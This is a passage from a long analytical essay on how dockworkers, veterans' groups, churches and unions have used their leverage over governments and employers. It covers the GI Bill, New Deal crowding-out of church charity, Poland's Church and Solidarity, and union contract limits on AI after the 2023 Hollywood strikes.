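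Dockworkers can still halt cargo as long as any step between the ship and the truck depends on them. Rotterdam has some of the most automated container terminals in the world, but workers called lashers still fasten and release the containers on deck by hand. In October 2025 a strike by several hundred lashers halted most of the port's container handling for several days.

Control over hiring decided who could fill in for strikers. AT&T chose and trained its own staff and had promoted many of its managers from the jobs that strikers left. The CWA saw this danger, and in the mid-1970s its members at one New Jersey company struck for three months over supervisors who did union work. Port employers hired through the union's halls and had few managers who could drive a crane. The halls also spread the remaining work among members, which gave them less reason to break with the union. Hiring halls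 cannot fully explain the difference, though, because the bottleneck would have protected even permanent crane drivers.

Dockworkers' unions are weaker when shipowners can avoid their hiring system, as they could in Britain. From 1947 a national scheme gave unions an equal say with employers over the registration and discipline of dockworkers in most large ports. Felixstowe, then too small to include, grew into the country's largest container port while London's old docks closed. In 1989 Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the scheme and defeated the strike that followed. American dockworkers have coast-wide contracts, so a shipping company cannot escape a strike in Oakland by sailing to Seattle. It can use the other coast, as many importers did during the long Pacific negotiations of 2022–23, but the railways could not have carried all the Atlantic coast's cargo across the country at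 a few days' notice.

Labour law explains less of the difference between the two groups, since the same federal law has protected their right to strike since 1935, and presidents have used their power to suspend strikes more often on dockworkers than on telephone workers. Regulation of the companies mattered more to the CWA, the telephone workers' union. While AT&T was a monopoly, the union could win good contracts even when its strikes stopped few calls. Once competitors with non-union staff entered the market, a telephone company that agreed to higher wages risked losing customers.

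The dockworkers were also luckier in their timing. AT&T made its first large investments in dial telephones during the 1920s, when company unions had just replaced the operators' own unions. By the time telephone workers had a strong national union, most local calls no longer needed an operator. Bridges had the support of dockworkers along the whole coast and negotiated before most containers had arrived, so employers still had to pay for his members' cooperation.

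The CWA survived by recruiting outside the telephone industry. It organised 34,000 New Jersey state employees in 1981 and later merged with unions of journalists, flight attendants and factory workers. By 2000 it had more than 700,000 members, but few of them could disrupt telephone service by striking. The dock unions stayed much smaller, and there are far fewer dock jobs than before containers, but their members can still close a port by striking.

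## Veterans' groups and membership federations in the United States

American veterans' groups and other large associations bargained mostly with politicians, whereas dockworkers and telephone operators bargained with employers who needed their work. Politicians needed soldiers in wartime and organised supporters at elections, but both needs fell in the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the large associations shrank, though veterans kept their benefits.

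### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

Great powers have fielded armies of millions for only a small part of modern history. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) measured the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The figures below are averages for years when those countries were at war.

| Century | Size of forces | Share of population |
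|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

The growth of mass armies has been attributed mainly to railways. An army on foot could carry little food, so it lived off the land it marched through, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could keep that many men supplied. Later, cruise missiles and other precision weapons let governments strike from a distance with fewer soldiers.

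To test this, Onorato and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, across 443 country-years of war. After 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in a war, armies were about 2 million men larger and took an extra 2.1 per cent of the population. After 1970, when cruise missiles became practical, armies shrank by about 1.2 million men, and the share of people in uniform fell almost to its level before 1859. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army, made no measurable difference across the thirteen countries.

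The evidence on railways is stronger than the evidence on missiles. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. This could be because states that wanted big armies built more railways, but earlier research found that governments expecting war usually took control of existing lines rather than laying more track. Britain's record also points to railways, because trains could supply soldiers but not ships. Between 1813 and 1917 its army grew by 1,231 per cent and its navy by a little over 150 per cent. The link between missiles and smaller armies disappears when the two world wars are left out. Great powers also fought few wars after 1970, and nuclear weapons may have reduced the need for large armies.

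### Soldiers and the vote

Von Knebel includes the need for mass armies among the reasons the vote spread, and cites research showing that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. One explanation is that the vote lets soldiers punish a government that promises them a better life after the war and then breaks its word.

Onorato and colleagues found that democracies mobilised about 1.3 per cent more of their population during wars than other states did. That fits the argument, but it shows that rights may help a government raise an army, not that soldiers win rights by serving.

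American history has examples both for and against the idea that people gain political rights when a country needs them for war. In September 1918 President Woodrow Wilson asked the Senate to give women the vote as a war measure. In 1971, while the draft was sending teenagers to Vietnam, the states ratified an amendment that lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. But more than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, and most of those who came home to the South could not vote until the 1960s. One reply to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay on weapons and government, objects that foot soldiers had overtaken mounted knights by about 1500 without bringing democracy to Europe.

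Rights can also outlast the need that helped to create them. Conscription ended in 1973, and eighteen-year-olds kept the vote.

### The American Legion and the GI Bill

Veterans of the First World War founded the American Legion in 1919. Its greatest success was the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans' college education and job training, guaranteed loans for homes and businesses, and gave unemployed veterans $20 a week for up to a year.

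The American Legion wrote the first draft of the GI Bill. According to the Legion's *The GI Bill*, a committee under John Stelle, a former governor of Illinois, reduced the Legion's demands to ten provisions. Harry Colmery, a former national commander, then wrote them out by hand in a Washington hotel room in December 1943. By then, about 75,000 medically disabled servicemen were coming home every month, according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library.

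The GI Bill nearly failed. Some members of Congress, parts of the armed forces and other veterans' groups opposed it. The Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW), the American Legion's main rival, disagreed with the Legion over strategy. By the VFW's account, some feared that Congress would never pass so many benefits in one package. In June 1944 a committee negotiating the final text split three to three. According to the Legion, its staff tracked down an absent congressman, John Gibson of Georgia, and flew him overnight to Washington to break the tie. Gibson told the committee that Americans were dying in Normandy and that he would expose anyone who voted against the bill. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 22 June.

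In 1944 the American Legion could not threaten a strike as dockworkers could, because most of its members had finished their service a quarter of a century earlier and serving soldiers could not walk out. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued in The American Prospect (2004) that the Legion's network of local chapters let it persuade both conservative and liberal members of Congress. She added that the Legion hoped to collect dues from many of the 16 million Americans who served in the Second World War.

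Politicians also had reason to fear what those 16 million might do if they came home and found no work. In 1932, about 20,000 unemployed veterans camped in Washington to demand early payment of a bonus, and President Herbert Hoover sent troops to drive them out. He lost the election that November. Congress approved early payment in 1936, over Roosevelt's veto.

The Legion's influence did not protect all veterans equally. Local officials and banks, especially in the South, denied many Black veterans the benefits the law promised them.

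### Veterans after the draft

About 3.5 million Americans were on active duty in 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War. By the early 2020s there were about 1.3 million, all of them volunteers. Veterans made up about 18 per cent of American adults in 1980 and 6 per cent in 2022.

The American Legion had about 3.3 million members in 1946. It now reports nearly 2 million on its website, in more than 12,000 local posts. Veterans of the Second World War kept it large for decades after the draft ended, so the full effect of having fewer soldiers on membership came only as those veterans died. In 2019 Congress helped the Legion recruit by opening membership to people who had served between officially recognised wars.

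The Legion lost prominent members sooner than ordinary ones. *Disconnection and Reorganization* (Skocpol, Cobb and Klofstad, 2005) uses official directories to trace the groups that Massachusetts state senators said they belonged to between 1900 and 2000. From the 1970s, senators stopped listing the Legion and the VFW faster than other men in the state left them. The share of members of Congress who had served in the armed forces also fell, from about three-quarters in the early 1970s to fewer than one in five by the early 2020s. Veterans' groups therefore had to explain military life to legislators who mostly had not served.

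### Why veterans' benefits survived

Veterans' benefits survived partly because the end of the draft gave each potential soldier more bargaining power. Under the draft, a man who refused to serve could go to prison, so the government did not need to offer him much. From 1973 every recruit could take a civilian job instead, so the armed forces had to persuade each one to join, even though they needed fewer people.

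Congress soon learned how much recruits valued the benefits when it closed the GI Bill to people who enlisted after 1976 and replaced it with a much less generous savings scheme. Recruiters then struggled to attract good candidates, although low military pay was also to blame. Congress created a new GI Bill in 1984 to help recruitment. In 2008, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, it passed a more generous one and let long-serving soldiers transfer the benefit to their families to encourage them to stay.

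The government was willing to compete for these recruits as individual job applicants, but not to let them bargain collectively. When a union of government employees considered organising soldiers in the 1970s, Congress responded with a 1978 law that made it a crime for service members to join a military union.

Recruitment explains less about spending on people who left the forces long ago. They still had votes, public sympathy and organisations that could embarrass a politician. In July 2022 Republican senators blocked a bill to expand health care for veterans exposed to toxic smoke from burning military waste. Veterans, some of them ill, camped on the steps of the Capitol for several days, and the Senate then passed the bill by 86 votes to 11. Sleeping outside in a Washington summer was hard enough to show how much the bill mattered to them, and the protest drew heavy news coverage. By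 then few senators had served in the military, and the veterans' groups had far fewer members than in 1946, but the groups could still do political damage to senators who refused them.

### The age of federations

The Legion was one of many American federations, national organisations with state branches and local chapters. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), Skocpol describes how such groups gave way to organisations run by paid professionals.

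Federations had local groups in small towns as well as big cities. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bowling with Uncle Sam* reports a study of 26 city directories from 1910, in which between 63 and 94.5 per cent of local groups belonged to a regional or national federation. In an early count, reported in Brookings' *Building Community Top-Down or Bottom-Up*, Skocpol's research team identified 55 associations that had enrolled at least 1 per cent of American adults at some time since 1790. In 1955, more than two dozen associations each enrolled at least that share, according to Skocpol's *Voice and Inequality*, and the biggest enrolled 12 per cent.

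Federations gave many people practice in running an organisation. The largest had 15,000 to 17,000 chapters, each with a dozen or more officers and committee leaders. Skocpol estimates that 3 to 5 per cent of American adults held such posts in the twenty largest federations alone in 1955. Blue-collar workers learned to chair meetings and keep accounts, and some rose to state or national office.

Politicians had two reasons to cultivate these groups. The federal government relied on them to help mobilise the public in wartime, and parties needed local people who could bring out voters at elections. The groups' membership grew during or after the Civil War and both world wars. Skocpol's team found that Americans founded associations in waves that coincided with intense party campaigning and close national elections.

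The federations used this position to influence policy. Between half and two-thirds of the twenty largest associations of the 1950s joined legislative campaigns or other public causes. The Fraternal Order of Eagles, a social club with lodges across the country, campaigned for Social Security, the federal pension system. But most federations excluded Black people, and many admitted only men or only women, so not everyone who needed this influence had it.

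### From members to mailing lists

The number of national associations rose from about 6,000 in 1960 to 23,000 in 1990, while many of the old federations shrank. The new groups often had no chapters, and some had no members. The General Federation of Women's Clubs had more than 826,000 members in 15,168 clubs in 1955. The National Organization for Women, the best-known feminist group founded in the 1960s, had about 280,000 members and 800 chapters at its peak in 1993, according to The American Prospect's *Associations Without Members*.

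Skocpol illustrates the change with two founders. In the nineteenth century Frances Willard built the Woman's Christian Temperance Union by travelling the country to recruit organisers, because she needed their dues and their influence with local legislators. Marian Wright Edelman started the Children's Defense Fund in 1973 with foundation grants, and she hired researchers and lobbyists. Other groups bought mailing lists and used computers to send appeals to hundreds of thousands of people. The scholars Kenneth Godwin and Robert Cameron Mitchell observed that members recruited by mail suited professional managers because they "contribute without 'meddling'".

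A federation that lost its members in 1900 lost its income, but a later group with a large foundation grant could carry on without them. Politicians also found substitutes, using television advertisements, pollsters and direct mail for much of the work that party volunteers and sympathetic lodges had once done.

Changes in Washington also made professional staff more valuable. From the 1960s, federal courts heard more lawsuits about public policy, Congress hired thousands of expert aides, and new agencies wrote detailed rules on civil rights and the environment. As a result, a lawyer in Washington could often achieve more than a thousand members in Ohio could. By 2011, membership associations made up barely a quarter of the organisations active in national politics, according to *Organizations and the Democratic Representation of Interests* (2015).

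Professional groups won many victories. Jeffrey Berry, a political scientist whose work Skocpol cites, found that citizens' groups increasingly beat business interests in Congress, particularly on environmental issues. These groups also crowded out unions and other groups that spoke for blue-collar Americans. A staff-run group can represent poor people well, as the Children's Defense Fund has, but its donors may stop giving if it presses for something they dislike.

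Some organisations kept or rebuilt their chapters. The National Rifle Association and the National Right to Life Committee recruited through sports clubs and churches and became important to Republican candidates. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, became similarly important to Democratic candidates. In a study of a more recent revival, Purucker (2026) spent three years with a large urban chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America. The organisation grew from about 6,000 members in 2015 to more than 90,000 in 2021. One of its members, Zohran Mamdani, became mayor of New York after a 2025 campaign that relied on tens of thousands of volunteers. These cases suggest that candidates still want help from groups that can supply organised supporters, especially in primary elections, where few people vote.

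### Soldiers, taxpayers and administrators

The political scientists Matthew Crenson and Benjamin Ginsberg offered a broader explanation in *Downsizing Democracy* (2002). Governments once encouraged ordinary people to take part in politics because they needed them as soldiers, taxpayers and administrators. Crenson and Ginsberg argued that the American government came to need them less in all three roles. Political leaders then had less reason to mobilise the public and instead pursued their aims through courts, agencies and lobbyists.

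The claim is strongest for soldiers, as the fall in the size of the armed forces shows. It is weaker for taxpayers, because individual income taxes and payroll taxes still provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue. The government needs workers' money as much as ever, but workers can no longer easily withhold it. Employers have deducted income tax from wages since 1943, so a tax strike by employees would need their employers' help.

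The government once relied on party supporters and local volunteers to do much public work. From the 1960s it paid professional charities to run many of its new social programmes, and a 1967 law gave states more money for such contracts. Skocpol and colleagues found a matching change among Massachusetts senators. At most 5 per cent listed ties to two or more charities, institutions or similar bodies without members before 1960, compared with at least 40 per cent after 1980. The government needs these charities' services, but those that depend on its contracts may hesitate to oppose it.

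### Television, generations and small groups

Robert Putnam, a political scientist at Harvard, gave less weight to government, and found no correlation between the size of a country's welfare state and the decline of its social ties. In *Bowling Alone* (2000) he attributed roughly half of the decline in civic life to generational change, as the unusually active generation that had lived through the Depression and the Second World War gave way to its less active children and grandchildren. He attributed about 25 per cent to television, 10 per cent to pressures of time and money, and 10 per cent to suburban sprawl and longer commutes. These were rough estimates made without a formal statistical model, and the effects of generation and television overlap.

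Television weakened associations much as crowding out does, by drawing members away even from groups whose help politicians still wanted.

The Massachusetts directories allow a partial test of Putnam's and Skocpol's explanations, and the results suggest that both are partly right. Among the groups that each senator listed, the share that drew members from all social classes was 26 percentage points lower for senators who arrived after 1965, even after accounting for birth dates, so generational change cannot be the whole explanation. Being born ten years later lowered the share by only about 3 points, but this would add up to a considerable difference between senators two generations apart. The senators were a small elite in one state, however, so their choices cannot show why factory workers stopped going to their lodges.

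In the same records, the average number of groups that senators listed fell after 1970, and veterans' associations accounted for virtually all of the fall. This connects the decline directly to war, even if it came from the passing of a generation, as Putnam would argue, because that generation joined the Legion after the government had needed it to fight.

Others think participation mostly changed form. The sociologist Robert Wuthnow estimated in the 1990s that 75 million adults, or 40 per cent, belonged to a small group that met regularly, such as a Bible class, a book club or a support group for people with an illness. Many also volunteered for a few hours or months at a time without joining an organisation. Small groups can help their members as much as lodges did, and often admit people the lodges turned away. But a book club has no branches in other congressional districts and no way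 to tell a senator how its members will vote.

### What happened before AI

Volunteering has declined much less than membership. Surveys by the Census Bureau and AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteering, found that 30 per cent of Americans aged 16 and over volunteered through an organisation in the year to September 2019. The figure fell to 23.2 per cent in 2021, during the pandemic, and recovered to 28.3 per cent in 2023. More than half of Americans also did favours for their neighbours in 2023. Masonic membership fell from about 4.1 million in 1959 to fewer than a million by the early 2020s, and the General Federation of Women's Clubs now has fewer than 100,000 members.

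Almost all of this decline came before AI systems that could write or hold a conversation were widely used. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the draft had been over for nearly fifty years and professional groups had long outnumbered membership associations in Washington. Older computers did contribute, by guiding missiles and sorting mailing lists. Volunteering fell between 2019 and 2021, too early for AI to be the cause, and rose during ChatGPT's first year. Any effect of AI on membership would have to appear as a further loss after ChatGPT's release, among associations that in many cases had already lost most of their members.

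## Churches, public welfare and falling membership

Church membership in the United States held up for decades after the lodges began to shrink. Gallup found that about 70 per cent of Americans belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque in 1999, and 47 per cent in 2020. Churches also provide some of the best evidence on crowding out, because economists can compare what congregations spent on the poor with what governments spent.

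### What governments wanted from churches

European governments long left much schooling, nursing and poor relief to churches, and rulers wanted clergy to tell people to obey. Napoleon was not devout, but he made an agreement with the Pope in 1801 because the French Revolution's attack on the Catholic Church had helped to provoke revolts in western France. He gained the Church's approval and the right to nominate its bishops, and priests came to depend on his government for their pay.

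France later replaced much of what the Church supplied. In the 1880s it made primary education free, compulsory and secular, and it trained its own teachers. In 1905 it stopped paying the clergy.

Until the 1930s, American churches did more for the poor than state and local governments. *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression* (Gruber and Hungerman, 2005) reports that congregations spent over $150 million in 1926 on projects other than their own upkeep, while state and local governments spent about $60 million on charitable programmes. The church figure includes foreign missions, so it overstates what went to poor Americans.

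### Church charity under the New Deal

Public aid grew more than sixfold between 1933 and 1939 under the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform. Church charity fell over the same years, either because public aid replaced it or because the Depression had made churchgoers poorer. To separate the two causes, Gruber and Hungerman collected the yearbooks of six large Protestant denominations and looked for differences in public relief spending that were unrelated to local hardship.

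States received more relief money when their representatives had served longer on the House Appropriations Committee. Its chairman, James Buchanan of Texas, died unexpectedly in 1937, and relief spending in Texas fell by 15 per cent the next year, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in other states.

Using such differences, they estimated that each dollar of relief reduced church charity by about 3 cents. Churches had been spending less than a tenth of what the New Deal went on to spend, so even losing all church charity would have meant a fall of less than 10 cents per dollar of relief. Church charity averaged $3.27 per member in 1929–32 and $2.30 in 1933–39. The model predicts $3.24 for the later period without the New Deal, so relief spending explains almost all of the fall. The timing also fits, since church charity stayed fairly steady through the worst of the slump and dropped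 sharply in 1933.

A separate test looked at states whose constitutions made it hard to borrow the money they needed to qualify for federal grants. Church charity fell less in those states than elsewhere. This method gave a larger estimate, about 6 cents per dollar, but the effect nearly disappeared when the economists left out one Presbyterian denomination. They also had no yearbook data for the Catholic Church, and their measure of charity included money sent to missions and denominational headquarters.

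The New Deal took over part of churches' work with the poor, which is different from drawing away their members. Churches did not clearly lose income, and their spending on salaries and buildings may even have risen, though that estimate is very imprecise.

### The welfare cuts of 1996

In 1996 Congress cut welfare and made many non-citizens ineligible for it. *Are church and state substitutes?* (Hungerman, 2005) used this change to study more than 10,000 congregations of the Presbyterian Church (USA) between 1994 and 2000. If churches replace government help, congregations in counties with many non-citizens should have increased their charity the most.

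Churches spent an extra 20 to 38 cents on their communities for each dollar of welfare that the government cut, assuming that other denominations responded as the Presbyterians did. But the cuts had no significant effect on donations or attendance. Four years may have been too short for people to change their habits, and many of the immigrants who lost benefits were probably not Presbyterians. Hungerman's *Diversity and Crowd-out* later examined Methodist churches after an expansion of disability benefits in 1991, and found that crowding out occurred almost entirely in fairly homogeneous communities.

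The 1996 result also shows why charity is a weak bargaining tool. A government that cuts benefits can expect churches to cover part of the gap and need not offer them anything in return, because few congregations would close a soup kitchen to put pressure on the government. Churches do occasionally withdraw a service. In 2006 Catholic Charities of Boston stopped arranging adoptions because Massachusetts would not let it turn away same-sex couples. The state kept its rule, and other agencies took over the work.

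The same 1996 law made it easier for religious organisations to receive public money for social services, and states adopted the policy at different times. *A quiet revolution* (American Economic Association, 2026) reports that Jeanet Bentzen, Alessandro Pizzigolotto and Lena Sperling found that church attendance rose in states that adopted it. Attendance rose among Protestants, especially evangelicals, who were mostly religious already. Public welfare can therefore strengthen churches if the government pays them to provide it.

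### Does public welfare empty churches?

Gill and Lundsgaarde (2004), in *State Welfare Spending and Religiosity*, applied the crowding-out argument to church attendance. Comparing countries (33, according to Christianity Today's *Will Obama's Vision Sabotage Religion?*), they found a strong negative relationship between welfare spending and religious participation, even after accounting for other aspects of modernisation.

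Storm (2017), in *Welfare spending reduces religious participation*, found a similar pattern in 31 European countries between 2002 and 2014. Her data followed countries over time, so lasting national differences cannot explain the whole pattern. She also found that regular churchgoers were less likely than others with the same household income to say they struggled to get by. This fits the idea that a congregation works as a kind of insurance, but neither study shows that welfare caused people to stay away from church. For example, religious voters may prefer a smaller welfare state.

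Stronger causal evidence comes from an American tax credit for low-paid workers, and it shows a small effect. *Identifying the causal effect of income on religiosity* (Silveus and Stoddard, 2020) used differences in the credit's value across states, years and family sizes to estimate the effect of income. Among young adults who attended services, an extra $1,000 a year reduced attendance by about one service, from an average of 16. The extra income had little effect on young adults' beliefs or on whether they attended at all.

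The long-run evidence is weaker still. In an early draft, *Why did religiosity decrease in the Western World during the twentieth century?*, Franck and Iannaccone concluded that the welfare state had significantly reduced religiosity. In the published version, *Religious decline in the 20th century West* (2014), which covers ten Western democracies, they attributed little of the decline to welfare. The finding should be treated with caution because it changed so much between drafts.

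The published version also found no support for the traditional view that people become less religious as they grow richer, move to cities and stay longer in school. *International Determinants of Religiosity* (Barro and McCleary, 2003) had found some support for that view in surveys from 61 countries. In the ten democracies, government spending on schools did reduce attendance, regardless of how many years pupils stayed in school. Franck and Iannaccone suspect that what schools taught mattered. *Institutions, Education, and Religious Change* (2026), a study of Colombia, supports part of this idea. A new curriculum weakened Catholic identification, but some people moved to Protestant churches and overall attendance did not fall.

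These studies show that governments can take over a church's charitable work fairly quickly, but they offer much weaker evidence that public welfare explains most of the fall in attendance.

### The membership record

Gallup's *Americans' Religious Engagement Holds at Lower Levels* gives annual averages up to 2025. Religion News Service supplies the 1992 attendance figure from the same series. Baptist News Global reports yearly results from Pew Research Center polls.

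| Share of American adults | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is "very important" to them (Gallup) | 70–75% in the 1950s and 1960s; 58% in 2012 | 47% |
| No religious affiliation (Gallup) | 2% in 1948 | 24% |
| Seldom or never attend services (Gallup) | 42% in 1992 | 57% |
| Identify with a religion (Pew) | 71% in 2020 | 70% |

The decline has slowed or stopped since 2020, depending on the measure. Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America* found no clear change in affiliation, prayer or attendance over the five years after 2020, and no evidence of a national revival among the young. The decline may well resume as younger Americans gradually replace the oldest. In 2025, 83 per cent of the oldest Americans identified with a religion, compared with 55 per cent of those born between 1995 and 2002.

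Germany's decline has been steeper. About 72 per cent of its people belonged to the Catholic Church or the main Protestant church in 1990, shortly after reunification, compared with about 45 per cent at the end of 2024. Members pay a church tax, which the state collects along with income tax, so leaving saves them money.

The German churches' welfare organisations, Caritas and Diakonie, employ more than 1.2 million people in hospitals, nurseries and care homes. Most of their funding comes from public funds, social insurance and fees. The government would struggle to replace these services quickly, even if few of the people who use them go to church.

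American churches have also kept political influence while losing members. According to the American Economic Association's summary, states that gave religious charities more access to public money were later more likely to ban same-sex marriage in their constitutions. In a poll by Gallup (2026), 39 per cent of Americans said religion was gaining influence on national life, up from 20 per cent two years earlier, although affiliation had hardly changed. The poll measures impressions, which can shift with the news. The figure reached 71 per cent in December 2001, after the September 11 attacks. But conservative Christians did gain allies in government when Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. If its members vote together, a smaller church can matter more to a politician than a larger, divided one.

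### Poland's Church and Solidarity

Poland's communist government tried to do without an independent church or union. It could not do without the Church, though it managed without the union for several years.

The great majority of Poles were Catholic, and the government had never managed to control their Church. In the 1950s the government sponsored "patriot priests" and a pro-government Catholic association called PAX, but few believers accepted them as substitutes for the bishops. The Church got most of its money from parishioners' donations and trained its own priests. From October 1978 it also had a Polish pope, John Paul II, whom the government could not dismiss or arrest. Millions of people came to see him when he visited Poland in June 1979, and Catholic volunteers kept order in the crowds.

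Solidarity began with a strike at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk in August 1980, which spread to hundreds of workplaces. The government needed exports to repay its large debts to Western banks, so it could not let ports, shipyards and mines stand idle. On 31 August it agreed to allow independent unions. Within about a year Solidarity had nearly ten million members in a country of 36 million.

General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law on 13 December 1981. The authorities cut off telephone service, interned thousands of activists and put major factories and mines under military discipline. Police shot dead nine miners while breaking a strike at the Wujek colliery. The government banned Solidarity in October 1982 and later set up official unions, which gained several million members, partly because they handed out holidays and other benefits.

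The Church stayed open throughout. Its parishes distributed food and medicine from abroad, helped the families of prisoners and, like Iran's mosques before the revolution, gave the opposition somewhere to meet. Solidarity had organised its members at work, where the state, as their employer, could dismiss them, but a parish did not depend on its members' jobs.

The government also wanted the bishops' help in keeping the public calm. On the day martial law began, the head of the Polish Church, Archbishop Józef Glemp, begged Poles not to fight one another. Many would have ignored the same appeal from a general. In October 1984 secret police officers murdered Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest known for his sermons in support of Solidarity. The government tried and imprisoned four officers, which was highly unusual in a communist state and suggests how much it feared a break with the Church.

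The Church survived partly because it asked for less than Solidarity did. It asked for building permits and the release of prisoners, while Solidarity claimed the right to organise workers independently, which threatened communist rule more directly. Glemp also tried to restrain outspoken priests, and many Solidarity supporters thought him too accommodating.

Martial law stopped the strikes but did not repair the economy. In 1987 the government held a referendum on its economic reforms and failed to win enough support. The state had replaced Solidarity with official unions, but new strikes in 1988 showed that these could not supply willing workers. By then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was unlikely to send troops to rescue the government. The government opened talks with Solidarity in February 1989, with Church representatives as observers. In June Solidarity's candidates won every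 seat open to them in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the new senate.

Church attendance in Poland later fell, but the Church's legal gains lasted. By the Church's own count, 57 per cent of Catholics expected at Sunday Mass attended in 1982, under martial law, and about 30 per cent did in 2024. Religious instruction returned to state schools in 1990, and parliament restricted abortion in 1993. A court tightened the abortion law in 2020, when attendance was already far below its peak. The Church's influence has begun to weaken. In 2025 a less sympathetic government halved religious instruction to one hour a week.

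### Chatbots, sermons and papal statements

Chatbots can offer some of the advice and company people seek from clergy, but they do not seem to have drawn many Americans away from religion so far. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who identify with a religion hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, while chatbots came into wide use. Affiliation is a crude measure, though, because people can take their problems to a chatbot instead of a pastor and still identify with a religion.

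Some churches have tried AI in worship. In June 2023 more than 300 people attended a Protestant service in Fürth, Germany. ChatGPT had written most of the service, and computer-generated figures led it from a screen. In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an AI "Jesus" in its confessional and recorded about 900 conversations. Staff told visitors that these were not confessions, because only a priest can give Catholics that sacrament.

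Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues reported in 2023 on an experiment at a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot sometimes preaches. Visitors who heard the robot gave less money than those who heard a human priest. The researchers argued that preachers persuade people partly by making sacrifices for their beliefs, which a robot cannot do. A priest's celibacy and a monk's poverty are examples. Much of a church charity's work does not depend on such sacrifices, and AI could take over its forms, translation and case notes sooner than sermons.

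The Holy See, the Catholic Church's central government, has treated AI partly as a labour issue. In January 2025, *Antiqua et nova* warned that AI could deskill workers, subject them to automated surveillance and enrich a few people at the expense of many. That May the new pope, Leo XIV, said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had addressed the Industrial Revolution in his 1891 encyclical *Rerum novarum*, which defended workers' right to form associations. He described AI as another industrial revolution with new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". In February 2026 he urged priests in Rome not to use AI to write their homilies.

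American evangelicals have addressed the government more directly. In May 2025 the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez organised an open letter to Trump. It supported AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knows how to control. About four in five white evangelical voters had voted for Trump six months earlier, which gave him a reason to listen.

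## Unions bargaining over AI since 2023

Unions lobby politicians, as churches do, but they have won most of their limits on AI through contracts with employers. Few workers have such contracts. Union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, had fallen a long way before generative AI existed. The American figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), the British ones from the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026), and the averages for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*.

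| | Earlier density | Latest density | Private sector | Public sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.1% (1983) | 10.0% (2025) | 5.9% | 32.9% |
| United Kingdom | 32.4% (1995) | 22.4% (2025) | 12.1% | 48.5% |
| OECD average | 30% (1985) | 15% (2023/24) | 10.1% | 41.3% |

Much of the fall in union density reflects new jobs whose holders never joined a union. Britain gained about 7.7 million employees between 1995 and 2025, while unions lost 544,000 members. If membership had stayed the same, density would still have dropped to about 24 per cent. The same calculation for the United States since 1983 gives about 12 per cent.

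Governments also contributed to the decline of unions. British unions reported 13.2 million members in 1979, when Margaret Thatcher took office, and 7.9 million in 1996. The share of workers covered by a collective agreement fell steeply in Britain and New Zealand after reforms limited industry-wide bargaining. Cazes, Garnero and colleagues, economists writing for the OECD, found that changes in the make-up of the workforce explain less than half of the decline in the share of workers in unions. In most of the countries they studied, younger generations were no less inclined to join than older ones.

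Unions are weakest in some of the office jobs that AI can do. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that unions represent 4.4 per cent of Americans in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent in finance, compared with about 36 per cent in education and libraries.

### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

Film and television writers do work that AI can imitate, but they have a strong union, as do actors. Each union bargains with nearly all the big studios at once through the studios' trade association, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP).

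The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on 2 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT was released. The guild had asked for limits on AI, and the studios had offered annual meetings to discuss technology instead. The strike lasted 148 days. Fortune (2023) reported that AI had seemed a lesser demand at first, but that no issue resonated more during the strike.

Under the settlement, as the WGA (2023) summarised it, AI cannot write or rewrite "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and similar work. A studio must tell a writer if any material it gives them came from AI. It cannot require a writer to use AI, but a writer may choose to if the studio agrees.

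Studios can still generate scripts under these rules, but they have much less reason to. A rewrite normally pays less than an original screenplay, so a studio might have generated a poor first draft and hired a writer cheaply to repair it. Under the contract, that writer counts as the script's first author, and the studio must pay that writer the full fee. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for most series, from three for a season of up to six episodes to six for a season of thirteen or more, and these minimums apply even if software halves the work.

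The guild did not win a ban on training AI with its members' scripts. It only reserved the right to argue that existing law or its contract already prohibits such training. The studios usually own the copyright, so writers cannot easily sue on their own.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike for 118 days starting in July 2023. Its main concern was the digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a performer's voice or appearance. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) distinguishes replicas that a studio makes while employing the actor from those created independently. Studios generally needed the actor's consent to use either kind in a new performance, and they had to describe the intended use. They also had to notify the union and bargain with it before using a "synthetic" performer, one that AI generates without copying any identifiable person.

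### Enforcing the rules

The writers' contract obliges studios to meet the guild and discuss how they use AI. Before the 2026 negotiations, the guild's magazine, *Written By*, reported that the guild had met every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate scripts or assigning AI material to writers. This is encouraging but weak evidence of compliance, because the guild depends on studios to disclose AI material and on writers to report it, and a writer may not recognise it. In November 2026, the WGA was still asking members, in its online guide *Artificial Intelligence*, to contact the guild if they came across AI at work.

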